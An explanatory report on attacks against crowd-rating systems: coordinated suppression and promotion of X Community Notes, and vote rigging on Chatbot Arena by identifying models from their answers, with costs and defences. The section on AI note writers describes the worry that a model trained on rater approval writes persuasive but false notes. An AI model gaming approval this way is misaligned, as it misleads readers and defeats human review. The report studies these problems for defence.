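X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, and Laprevotte used their ratings to judge quality. These users favoured the rule's additional notes 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Lowering the threshold of X's second model produced additions that scored about two percentage points higher than the rule's, so X may not need precedents to publish more notes. In simulated attacks, adding the rule made it harder for coordinated accounts to suppress a note but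 easier for them to promote one.

About a third of the notes that the rule published early would no longer have qualified by the time their status locked. X could keep rechecking them, which would leave 22,351 additions with 91.0% approval, but readers would then see more notes appear and then disappear. The replay also assumes that people would have given the same ratings if a note had appeared sooner, and evidence from X's existing notes suggests otherwise.

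### How often displayed notes disappear

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. An earlier analysis of the same collection, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), found that every note that lost helpful status went back to "needs more ratings" rather than to "not helpful". The 30.2% is far above Server Fault's 0.7% reopening rate, but X's software reconsiders every displayed note without an appeal.

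Notes that disappear still reach many readers. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed notes for 48 hours and found that those that disappeared did so a median of 15.5 hours after X first rated them helpful. The posts they were attached to received about 66% of their views while a helpful note was in place.

Displaying a note changes who rates it and how. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after. The number of ratings rose immediately by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's rated the note more favourably after it appeared, while those with opposing records rated it less favourably. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts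 with many followers. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than those on posts by right-leaning authors.

Chuai and colleagues blame the disappearance of notes more on polarised raters than on poor notes. When they removed the later ratings of people with opposing records and reran the algorithm, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing a note's most likely critics will usually raise its score whether or not they were right. Some notes would also have disappeared without hostile raters, because a few generous early ratings can lift a borderline note over the threshold before later ratings bring it down.

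### How a post's author can contest a note

According to X's help page, an author who disagrees with a note can ask for additional review. X does not explain there who carries out the review, how long it takes or how often it succeeds, so readers cannot calculate the appeal load or reversal rate. Anyone can also report a note that breaks X's rules, but X says its staff cannot edit notes. Meta offers authors a similar review, according to its *Community Notes* page.

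Contributors can object to a note by rating it unhelpful or by writing a rival note saying none is needed. A rival note does not reliably keep a correction off the post. Research reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that posts with such a rival note were more likely than others to end up with a published note, perhaps because disputed posts attract more attention from raters.

Some users whose posts receive notes ask their followers to rate the notes as unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which had posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine without credible evidence. A note correcting the claim gained helpful status after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost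 its status. Three in ten displayed notes lose their status anyway, so the timing does not prove that the subscribers were responsible. But researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other similar requests from this channel or another.

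## Community Notes: what coordinated raters can do, and the defences

Coordinated raters can try to hide an accurate Community Note or get a misleading one displayed. Hiding a note is easier because a note needs support from both sides of the viewpoint scale, so raters on either side can block it.

### Why a few raters can hide a note

In the simplified model from the previous section, a note scores 0.5 if ten raters at −1 and ten at +1 all call it helpful, which clears X's threshold of 0.40. If three more raters at +1 call it unhelpful, the average rating on that side falls to 0.77. This lowers the height of the fitted line at the centre from 1 to 0.885 and the note's score to 0.385, below the threshold. The three raters don't have to disguise their views, and could be ordinary supporters of the politician whose post the note corrects.

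Laprevotte measured the same imbalance on real notes, using a reconstruction of the core model. The test added one rating from each of a small number of coordinated accounts with established rating histories to 10,000 published notes and 10,000 pending ones.

| Coordinated accounts | Published notes hidden | Pending notes promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 4.0% |
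| 10 | 82.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 66.5% |

One account can hide so many notes because most of them score only slightly above the 0.40 needed for publication. The median note that X published scored 0.416 in this reconstruction. The live system is probably harder to attack, since the reconstruction leaves out several of X's filters, such as a rule that in some cases keeps a published note up until its score falls below 0.39. Honest people may also keep rating the note and cancel out the attack.

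Laprevotte's proposal to publish notes by precedent would make notes harder to hide but easier to promote. If X added it to the core model, one account could hide 5.6% of notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% instead of 4.0%. A stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one supporting rating, cuts the 17.7% to 11.9% but loses nearly half of the extra notes that the proposal would publish.

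### Saboteurs who become the consensus

Truong and colleagues studied sabotage of the whole system. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and ran X's published algorithm on 1.84 million ratings, or about 92 per note. They set each note's true helpfulness in advance, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes exactly.

With honest raters, the algorithm missed about 40% of helpful notes in the mildest case (30–40%, according to the paper's discussion) and over 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were strongly partisan, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were unhelpful.

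They then turned some of the raters into saboteurs, who rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down helpful ones. The saboteurs did not coordinate. Once they made up about 12% of raters and did this every time, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. If they marked down helpful notes only about 70% of the time, the same result required more than 20% of raters to be saboteurs.

X has a filter that should catch saboteurs by discarding the ratings of anyone who matches the algorithm's final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. Suppose a saboteur rates 30 notes, half of them good, and calls them all unhelpful. If the algorithm still classes the good notes as helpful, the saboteur matches it on only 15, and the filter discards their ratings. But if enough saboteurs join in, the algorithm classes the good notes as unhelpful too, and the saboteur matches on all 30. An honest rater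 who called the 15 good notes helpful now matches on only half, so the filter discards the honest rater's ratings instead.

In the simulations, the filter removed nearly all the saboteurs until they made up roughly 12% of raters, when it stopped working. Switching it off made little difference to the results, so the filter was effective mainly when there were too few saboteurs to do much damage.

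Truong and colleagues also simulated saboteurs who marked down helpful notes from only one side. The algorithm began hiding more of that side's notes when about 5% of raters were saboteurs, and at about 20% it hid every helpful note they targeted. Notes on the other side were unaffected. This attack probably needs more people because each saboteur rates half the notes honestly. Against this attack, the filter also removed more honest raters than saboteurs.

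The simulation's "coordinated" raters share only a target and never communicate. Ordinary partisans who dislike accurate corrections of their own side could have the same effect without coordinating. When the honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, saboteurs making up as little as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

On the real system, 12% of raters would be about 156,000 people. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, counted about 1.3 million people who had rated at least one note by December 2025. But the most active fifth of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, four times the average per person. If the share of ratings is what matters, about 39,000 of these active raters could supply 12% of them. Nobody knows how many real raters behave like the simulated saboteurs.

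Research so far does not fit the prediction that most published notes could be unhelpful. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. The prediction about hidden notes is harder to dismiss, because researchers can't tell from published notes how many good ones are missing.

### Faking agreement between opponents

An attacker who controls several accounts can try to get a bad note displayed by having them rate earlier notes as if they held opposing viewpoints, then having them all rate the bad note helpful. Selvam and colleagues tested what such accounts could achieve against the core model, using real notes less than two weeks old.

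Up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median needed fewer than ten extra ratings to pass the threshold, assuming the accounts rating them had more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts acquired. With the viewpoints the simulated accounts did acquire, the figure was 7.0%. In the lowest-scoring quarter, at most 1.0% of notes could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings, and none of those that had scored low enough for X to call them unhelpful could. Borderline notes were the easiest to push over the threshold. Including them, up to 31.6% of all notes under the threshold could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings.

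Laprevotte's figure of 18.3% for ten accounts is of the same order of magnitude as Selvam's, though it comes from different notes and a different reconstruction. This agreement matters because four of Selvam's co-authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which owns X, while Laprevotte is at Harvard.

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note. Ten accounts need ten verified phone numbers at $3 each, and the time spent casting ten votes is worth about 50 cents. This rough figure covers only one month of phone service, but an account must be six months old to take part, and keeping ten numbers for six months would cost $180. It also leaves out the work of giving each account a suitable history. But an attacker can reuse the accounts on many notes, which lowers the cost per note.

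A misleading note might not stay up for long, because if the raters it attracts mark it down, the attacker has to find more support. But half a day may be long enough to serve the attacker's purpose.

### Detecting raters who move together

X adds several safeguards around the core model that Selvam and colleagues describe but did not include in their test. One looks for groups of accounts whose ratings coincide suspiciously often. X may drop their ratings, or recalculate scores without them and look for notes whose scores change a lot.

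This makes reusing accounts risky. Ten accounts that rate the same note look like any other ten raters, but if the same ten all rate the same fifty notes, the pattern is hard to explain by chance. An attacker can avoid this by buying new accounts or varying which ones take part, but both raise the cost of the attack.

Honest raters can also rate alike without coordinating. Nudo and colleagues found that people return to notes about the same authors far more often than chance would predict. The curve they fitted to the number of different authors each person's ratings covered levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when they shuffled the authors at random. Two strangers who both follow the same senator closely may therefore rate dozens of the same notes in the same way. Selvam and colleagues don't report how often the detector mistakes such people for a ring. Outsiders also don't know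 how often Stack Overflow's vote-cancelling script cancels honest votes.

Another safeguard requires at least four, and sometimes more, helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. It stops a one-sided crowd from publishing a note that hardly anyone on the other side has seen. It adds little protection against attackers who fake viewpoints, because their accounts already appear to come from both sides.

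### Rechecking without the busiest raters

X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters (about 1,300 people, counting everyone who has ever rated). If the new score is too low, the note must gather more ratings before X displays it. An attacker who keeps using the same accounts will eventually push them into this group.

Nudo and colleagues show why such a check is useful. They reran X's published code without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3.0%) lost their helpful status. Another 7,768 notes stopped being rated "not helpful". When they removed the 10,000 most active raters (about 0.8% of the total, not the 0.007% the paper gives), 69% of the notes rated "not helpful" in either the original run or the rerun had that rating in both.

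The rerun shows how much influence someone could gain by controlling a few very busy accounts. It overstates how much could change in practice, because it also rescored old notes that X would have locked after two weeks. It is not evidence that the ten were manipulating anything, since removing a note's supporters often lowers its score, whoever they are.

The busiest raters are also unusually partisan. Nudo and colleagues estimated each rater's political leaning from their ratings of notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. The most active tenth split into two well-separated camps, the larger of which leaned Republican, while less active raters were more mixed. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how many ratings one person can contribute, or giving less weight to the most active raters. Either would reduce the influence of partisans, but these raters supply many of the programme's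 ratings, and notes already get fewer ratings than they used to.

### Asking a random sample

In response to the work by Selvam and colleagues, X added a defence that uses ratings the system itself requests. Contributors normally choose which notes to rate, so an attacker can direct every account to the target note. X now recalculates a note's score from the requested ratings alone and does not display the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score.

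Selvam and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 1% sample. Suppose the attacker needs ten ratings and the system asks a random 1% of contributors about each note. Each of the attacker's accounts then has one chance in a hundred of being asked, so the attacker needs

10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 accounts

to expect ten places in the sample. At $3 each, they cost $3,000 instead of $30. Even with 1,000 accounts, the attacker would get ten or more places only about 54% of the time, and a 95% chance would take nearly 1,600. Honest contributors can still rate whatever they like, and their ratings still count towards the ordinary score.

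Other ways of making attacks harder do more harm to honest users. Selvam and colleagues considered stricter identity checks, which would shut out some legitimate contributors, and tests to block automated voting, which would slow everyone down. A higher publication threshold would hide more good notes. They also considered sorting raters along several dimensions instead of one, but the algorithm might then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste in humour or writing style.

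How well the sample protects against attackers depends on who answers. If one in ten honest contributors answers a request but every attacking account does, the attacker's share of the answers is about ten times its share of the requests. There may also be too few answers to compare. Of 11,498 notes that only Laprevotte's rule would have added in one comparison, just 635 had the three requested ratings needed to grade them. But X had not published these notes, and it may collect more requested ratings on notes closer to publication.

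A more serious gap is that the check, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only withhold a note, not restore one that saboteurs have hidden. The same is true of the recheck that leaves out the busiest raters and of the minimum number of ratings required from each side. Dropping the ratings of suspicious groups could restore a hidden note, but only if the saboteurs leave a recognisable pattern. X's defences are therefore stronger against getting a note shown, which was already harder than hiding one.

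How well the safeguards work together is also uncertain. Selvam and colleagues do not report testing their attack on the complete system. Their employer benefits if readers trust the safeguards, though the team did publish a weakness in its own product. X has also included the new defence in its public code, and outside researchers could repeat the test with the safeguards switched on.

### Organised down-rating on X

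The best evidence of a real campaign is Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*. It describes five accounts that worked to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other Conservative accounts during the 2024 general election. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts and wrote rival notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

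The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts were working together. Voting down one party's corrections is weaker evidence, because many partisans do that on their own. Indicator reports that notes on these posts lost their helpful status more often than usual. It is less clear how much of this the five accounts caused, because Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts and popular accounts disappear more often than most. A fair comparison would use notes on other leading British politicians during the same weeks. Some of the notes may also have deserved to lose their status, since Indicator acknowledges that the group's arguments were not always wrong. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts.

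A larger effort seems to have achieved less. According to The Federalist's *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024), Kamala Harris's presidential campaign ran a Discord chat server with a channel devoted to Community Notes. An employee of the Democratic National Committee urged volunteers there to vote down a note on one of the campaign's posts. Paid staff also wrote notes against Donald Trump's campaign and asked volunteers to rate them helpful. A training module explained how to earn the right to write notes.

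The article in The Federalist, a conservative outlet that was hostile to Harris, is inconsistent about the results. It suggests that the volunteers may explain why so few of the campaign's posts carried notes, but later calls their efforts "largely ineffective". One volunteer complained at length on the server about the safeguards against bias. The bridging algorithm would have made it hard for volunteers from one party to promote notes. Voting down corrections of Harris's posts should have been easier, but the article gives no figure for how many notes disappeared.

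Public appeals to followers are a different problem for X's detectors. If a thousand subscribers each respond once and never again rate the same notes as each other, their histories contain no repeated pattern to detect. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) found the Telegram requests to vote down notes by searching for phrases such as "please rate this community note", which would have missed requests in private groups or in different words. A researcher at the Center for Countering Digital Hate told the magazine that X should probably rely on a narrower group of contributors it has vetted. That would keep out many casual brigaders, but it would also let X control who can join the crowd.

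Truong and colleagues suggest watching for the effects of suppression rather than looking for the people behind it. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while the share for other notes rose slightly. X could look for a similar gap between notes on different parties' posts. Sorting notes by the party of the post's author would be safer than using the algorithm's estimate of each note's viewpoint, because sabotage makes that estimate less accurate. Nudo and colleagues used a collection of 218,382 notes already labelled by the author's party. A sudden drop in the share of notes published on one party's posts would justify a closer look, though it could also mean that people had started writing worse notes on those posts.

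## Community Notes with AI writers and human raters

Since September 2025, X has let AI agents write Community Notes, but only people may rate the notes. How many notes an agent can publish depends on how human raters judged its earlier ones.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which people and language models submit notes to a single pool, human raters judge them all, and the bridging formula determines which ones appear. Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argue that readers trust a note because of who approved it, regardless of who drafted it. If they are right, a platform can automate the writing and keep that trust as long as people still approve the notes.

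The ratings would also train the AI writers. A second model would learn to predict how raters with different views would judge a draft. The system would combine those predictions into an expected helpfulness score and train the writers to raise it. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from community feedback.

### How an AI writer earns the right to publish

X's Community Notes team describes its AI writer programme in Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. An operator registers an X account with a verified phone number and email address, and software then tests the agent's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A classifier trained on past notes and ratings also scores each note on whether raters are likely to think it addresses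 the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the trial notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that people had rated helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published a note and 19 were still active. Only five failed the classifier's test. The others either never finished their 50 notes or passed the test but published nothing.

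After admission, human ratings set the agent's daily limit through its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all notes counted

If an agent has 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided, its hit rate is 10% (15 minus 5, out of 100) and it may publish up to 50 notes a day. A rate of 20% raises the limit to the maximum of 500. On comparable notes, human writers have a hit rate of about 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to five notes a day. If raters reject eight of an agent's last ten decided notes, its limit drops to two a day, which still leaves it a chance to recover.

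These limits apply to each account, and one operator can run several accounts. The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, which runs X. It submitted about 40,000 notes in four weeks of June 2026, or about 1,430 a day, so it must have used at least three accounts to stay within the limits. A spammer could also use several accounts to submit more notes, although each account would have to pass the test and build its own record.

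AI writers must also choose what to write about from X's lists of posts that users have questioned. The shortest list, with about 428 posts a day, contains posts for which several people requested a note. The longest has about 24,000, including posts where a user merely asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the claim was true. A writer can see the longest list only if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100 over 90 days.

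### Who writes the notes now

In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Li and colleagues had hoped to avoid a new version of top-down fact-checking. But the platform's owner now writes half of the displayed notes, though human raters can still reject any note.

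Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of displayed notes in September 2026, the output of all other writers had fallen by about 11%. Human writers' output must have fallen at least as much, because the other writers include AI writers.

Li and colleagues had warned that people might lose interest in writing notes once AI wrote so many of them. But research described by Indicator found that notes, contributors and ratings had all declined in the three months after Grok's launch, perhaps because users could ask the chatbot instead. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* also found that the number of notes people proposed held fairly steady until March 2026, at 54,000 to 70,000 a month.

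### Whether AI notes do better

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compared 31,464 AI notes with about 392,000 human ones written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. Part of this gap arises because about 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. AI writers cannot write such notes, and X does not display them. Without them, the human rate would be about 11%. The AI writers also worked only on posts that users had already questioned, where a note was more likely to be welcome.

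Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. Their AI writer wrote 1,614 notes over three months, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. This time the human notes did better: X displayed 18.0% of them and 13.1% of the AI notes. But the AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, and where both kinds of note existed, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also received a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes, and the scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings.

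To separate quality from timing, Li and Bakker analysed the 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. By the fitted equation, the advantage was also 0.10 for a rater at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.01 for one at +0.5, on the right. A note needs support from both sides to be displayed, so the average advantage overstates how much AI notes' higher ratings would help them get displayed.

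They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, but the difference in how many notes qualified for display was too small to rule out chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note got the higher rating in 54% of the rest. These results are good evidence that a well-built AI writer can match human volunteers, but weaker evidence that it beats them.

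Success rates seem to have fallen as AI output grew. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that X displayed 14.1% of AI notes written between February and May 2026, compared with the earlier 18.0%. In June, the Community Writer submitted notes on about 37,600 posts from its four main lists, and X displayed one of its notes on 9.3% of those posts. The figures cover different writers, and the Community Writer withdraws many notes early. But an agent that writes more must eventually take on posts where a note is less likely to succeed.

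### Notes that please raters when they are wrong

These studies measure whether raters approve of a note, which can differ from whether the note is accurate. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to earn helpful ratings may learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false. As models improve, they could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

The reasons raters gave for their ratings of Li and Bakker's notes are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. Raters who liked a note praised its sources more often when AI had written it (58% against 51%). Among critical ratings, about the same share called the note incorrect whether AI (24%) or people (23%) had written it. Raters may approve of a row of news links without opening them. Independent experts could test this by checking a random sample of displayed notes without knowing who wrote them.

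The Community Writer relies heavily on predicted approval. One of its two writing models learned from what people had previously found helpful, and another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. A separate filter checks the evidence by comparing screenshots of the cited pages with the images in the post. This could catch a note that misidentifies a photograph, but the filter applies only to posts with media.

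Raters are better placed to catch notes that correct something that needed no correction, another common fault. "Note not needed" appeared in 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings of AI notes that the R Street Institute examined, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. An ordinary reader can spot that mistake immediately, without the research needed to catch a plausible but false statistic.

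### Similar notes crowding out variety

Li and colleagues also expected AI writers to converge on a bland, inoffensive style. Training for the highest predicted score would encourage this, so they suggested rewarding notes that try a different approach. X's entry test probably encourages it further, because every AI writer has to satisfy the same classifier. The Community Writer uses that classifier again to choose among its drafts.

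So far, AI notes have added some variety in sources. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers, and X itself in 4.2%, compared with 18.7%. AI and human writers also cover partly different posts. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI notes on those 42% of posts, found them helpful and decided not to write their own. Some may have done so, but others may never have seen the post, or may have given up competing with a faster writer. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. If people stop writing because an adequate note already exists, raters lose the chance to choose a better one.

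### When notes outgrow ratings

Li and colleagues also worried that AI would produce notes faster than people could rate them. The R Street Institute's data contain about 33.6 million ratings of 423,915 notes, an average of 79 each. If the number of notes rose tenfold and the number of ratings stayed the same, the average would fall to 7.9. X generally requires at least ten ratings to display a note but only five to class it as unhelpful, so a note with the average number of ratings could be classed as unhelpful but generally could not be displayed.

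Most notes would get fewer ratings than the average, because a few popular notes collect a large share of them. De and colleagues found a median of 23 raters for human notes and 12 for AI notes, and these medians would fall to about two and one. The scoring formula would also hold back more notes, since it requires stronger approval when a note has few ratings.

Arora and colleagues' figures for the first half of 2026 imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%, far less than the number of notes. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte now sees choosing among notes, rather than writing them, as the main bottleneck.

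AI writers can reduce the problem by using fewer ratings per displayed note. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each displayed AI note and 908 for each displayed human note. Even at the AI rate, however, the 33.6 million ratings would have yielded about 111,000 displayed notes instead of 41,000. That is 2.7 times as many, well short of what a tenfold rise in notes would require.

The Community Writer saves ratings by withdrawing its weaker notes. A model checks incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. Partly for this reason, the Community Writer wrote 41% of notes in June but used only 22% of ratings. Deleted notes still count against its hit rate, so deleting them does not improve that rate. But early deletion gives the first raters more power, and a few hostile early raters might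 get a good note withdrawn before anyone else sees it.

Asking people to improve AI drafts has not worked well so far. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Revision made the notes more helpful, but X displayed only 1.8% of them. Each new version starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The median collaborative note had only five raters, counting everyone who rated any version.

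The R Street Institute proposes showing raters the notes of successful writers first. It estimates that 6,193 of 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would be displayed if enough people rated them. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that reached a decision. Contributors can skip notes that they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings may be a sign of disapproval. Giving successful writers priority would also make it harder for newcomers to collect the ratings they need to build a record.

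### Whether AI should rate as well

X has not let AI agents rate notes. Miller and colleagues say that only human ratings can make a note appear. One reason to keep it that way is that people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a varied crowd's verdict more readily than that of a company's model. Another is that if models trained on past ratings both wrote and judged notes, they could make and approve the same persuasive errors, with no new human judgement to correct them.

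The R Street Institute argues for AI raters because human attention is the scarcest resource. Several models, trained to represent different political viewpoints, would assess notes first and help promising ones reach people sooner. Their ratings would carry less weight than human ones, the public data would label them as AI, and reviewers would check them regularly for bias. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) goes further and suggests using classifiers to predict readers' reactions, so that notes can appear before enough people have rated them. Real reactions would then confirm or correct the prediction. This would help most in the first few hours, when a misleading post spreads fastest, but readers would sometimes see notes that people later rejected.

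Li and colleagues prefer using AI to help human raters. One model would challenge a note by checking its sources and looking for counter-evidence, another would defend it, and a person would decide. This could make persuasive errors easier to spot. It might also slow each rating and worsen the shortage of rater time, unless the models saved raters more time on research than it took to read the debate.

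AI already makes many of the decisions that come before a vote. Classifiers determine which agents may enter, and the Community Writer's models discard most of its drafts and delete some notes after three ratings. Although people can reject any note that reaches them, they have no way to recover a good one that a model discarded first. X could measure this loss by sending raters a small random sample of the discarded drafts and counting how many they found helpful.

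## Chatbot Arena: a crowd ranking of AI models

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and a company now called Arena runs it. Contributors to Community Notes mostly choose which notes they rate, but Arena's software picks the two models and hides their names until the user has voted. Someone who wants to vote for a particular model therefore has to wait until it comes up and recognise its answer.

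### From single votes to a ranking

A user types any request, reads two models' answers and votes for one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the user casts it before seeing the models' names.

A simple win rate would flatter models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every AI model a score, and chooses all the scores together so that they fit the whole record of votes as closely as possible. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their scores:

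P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

In the week to 6 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the general ranking with 1507 points and its Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 1505, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. That two-point lead gave Fable 5 a 50.3% chance of winning a vote between the two. Its chance against the model in twelfth place, 18 points behind, was 52.6%. A lead of 100 points would give it a 64% chance.

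The margins of error on the top two scores were ±5 and ±4, larger than the gap between the scores. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions the margins allow.

### How many false votes it takes

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) simulates an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker votes only when one of the two models on screen seems to be the target, which it identifies correctly 95% of the time.

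| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Pairs of answers requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That was true for six of the eight one-place moves they tested among the top five models. Moving GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125 votes, probably in part because it already had 77,509. The attacker also had to request about 60 pairs of answers for each vote, because any one model seldom came up.

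The September 2026 ranking looks about as easy to disturb. Opus 4.6 had 72,099 votes, and if it won about half its contests, roughly 400 extra wins would have tied it with Fable 5. Readers who checked the rank spread would have learned little from the two models trading places, but a headline about the new leader would probably not mention the spread.

### What anonymity protected

Hiding model names stops honest voters from favouring a brand, but it works much less well against someone determined to cheat. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise a model from the words in its answers, and the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested. Arena already discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name, but this blocks only the crudest way of identifying a model. A company trying to promote its own model would recognise that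 model's answers even more easily.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a contest. The ranking method calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's rank, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. In their simulations, 20,000 votes cast with this strategy raised target models by about ten places, from an average of 92nd out of 129. Voting only in the targets' own contests raised them by about four. Targets still rose five or six places when they never appeared in any of the attacker's contests.

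Min and colleagues also report gains in rank from only hundreds of votes. They count every contest the attacker enters as a vote, so their totals correspond to the right-hand column of the table above. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify the models from their answers, the average gain was about five places when the attacker had the full voting record and three when the attacker had only the public scores. Publishing votes lets outsiders check the ranking, but it apparently also helps attackers.

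Neither team cast false votes on the live site. Arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### Which defences raised the cost

Huang and colleagues put the cost of attacking an undefended site at $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated visitors. Logins matter most when the site also limits each account. If each account could request only 100 pairs of answers, moving a model from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts.

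Another proposal is to ignore votes on requests that someone has used before. An attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each request, at about $2.20 each, and the same move would cost more than $450,000. Min and colleagues' results suggest this figure is too high. Their classifier picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on requests that weren't in its training data, so an attacker might not need to retrain it for each request.

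The site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking in those contests. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. Min and colleagues found that mixing in some normal votes cut the detection rate for one of their strategies to 20%, while reducing the gain in rank by less than 15%.

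They also tried a filter that discarded surprising results. When it removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the gain fell from about ten places to six or seven. But such a filter would also badly distort the results of honest voting, because a model that deserved to win a quarter of its contests against a stronger rival would get no credit for those wins.

Even with good defences, a wealthy attacker could hire real people to vote. Requiring logins may also change how some users behave, because they are no longer anonymous.

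### Testing many versions and publishing one

A company can also improve its position without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions under code names and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 versions on the main site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the first three months of the year, while academic laboratories had none.

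Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, each scored with a margin of error of ±10 points, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average, purely by luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

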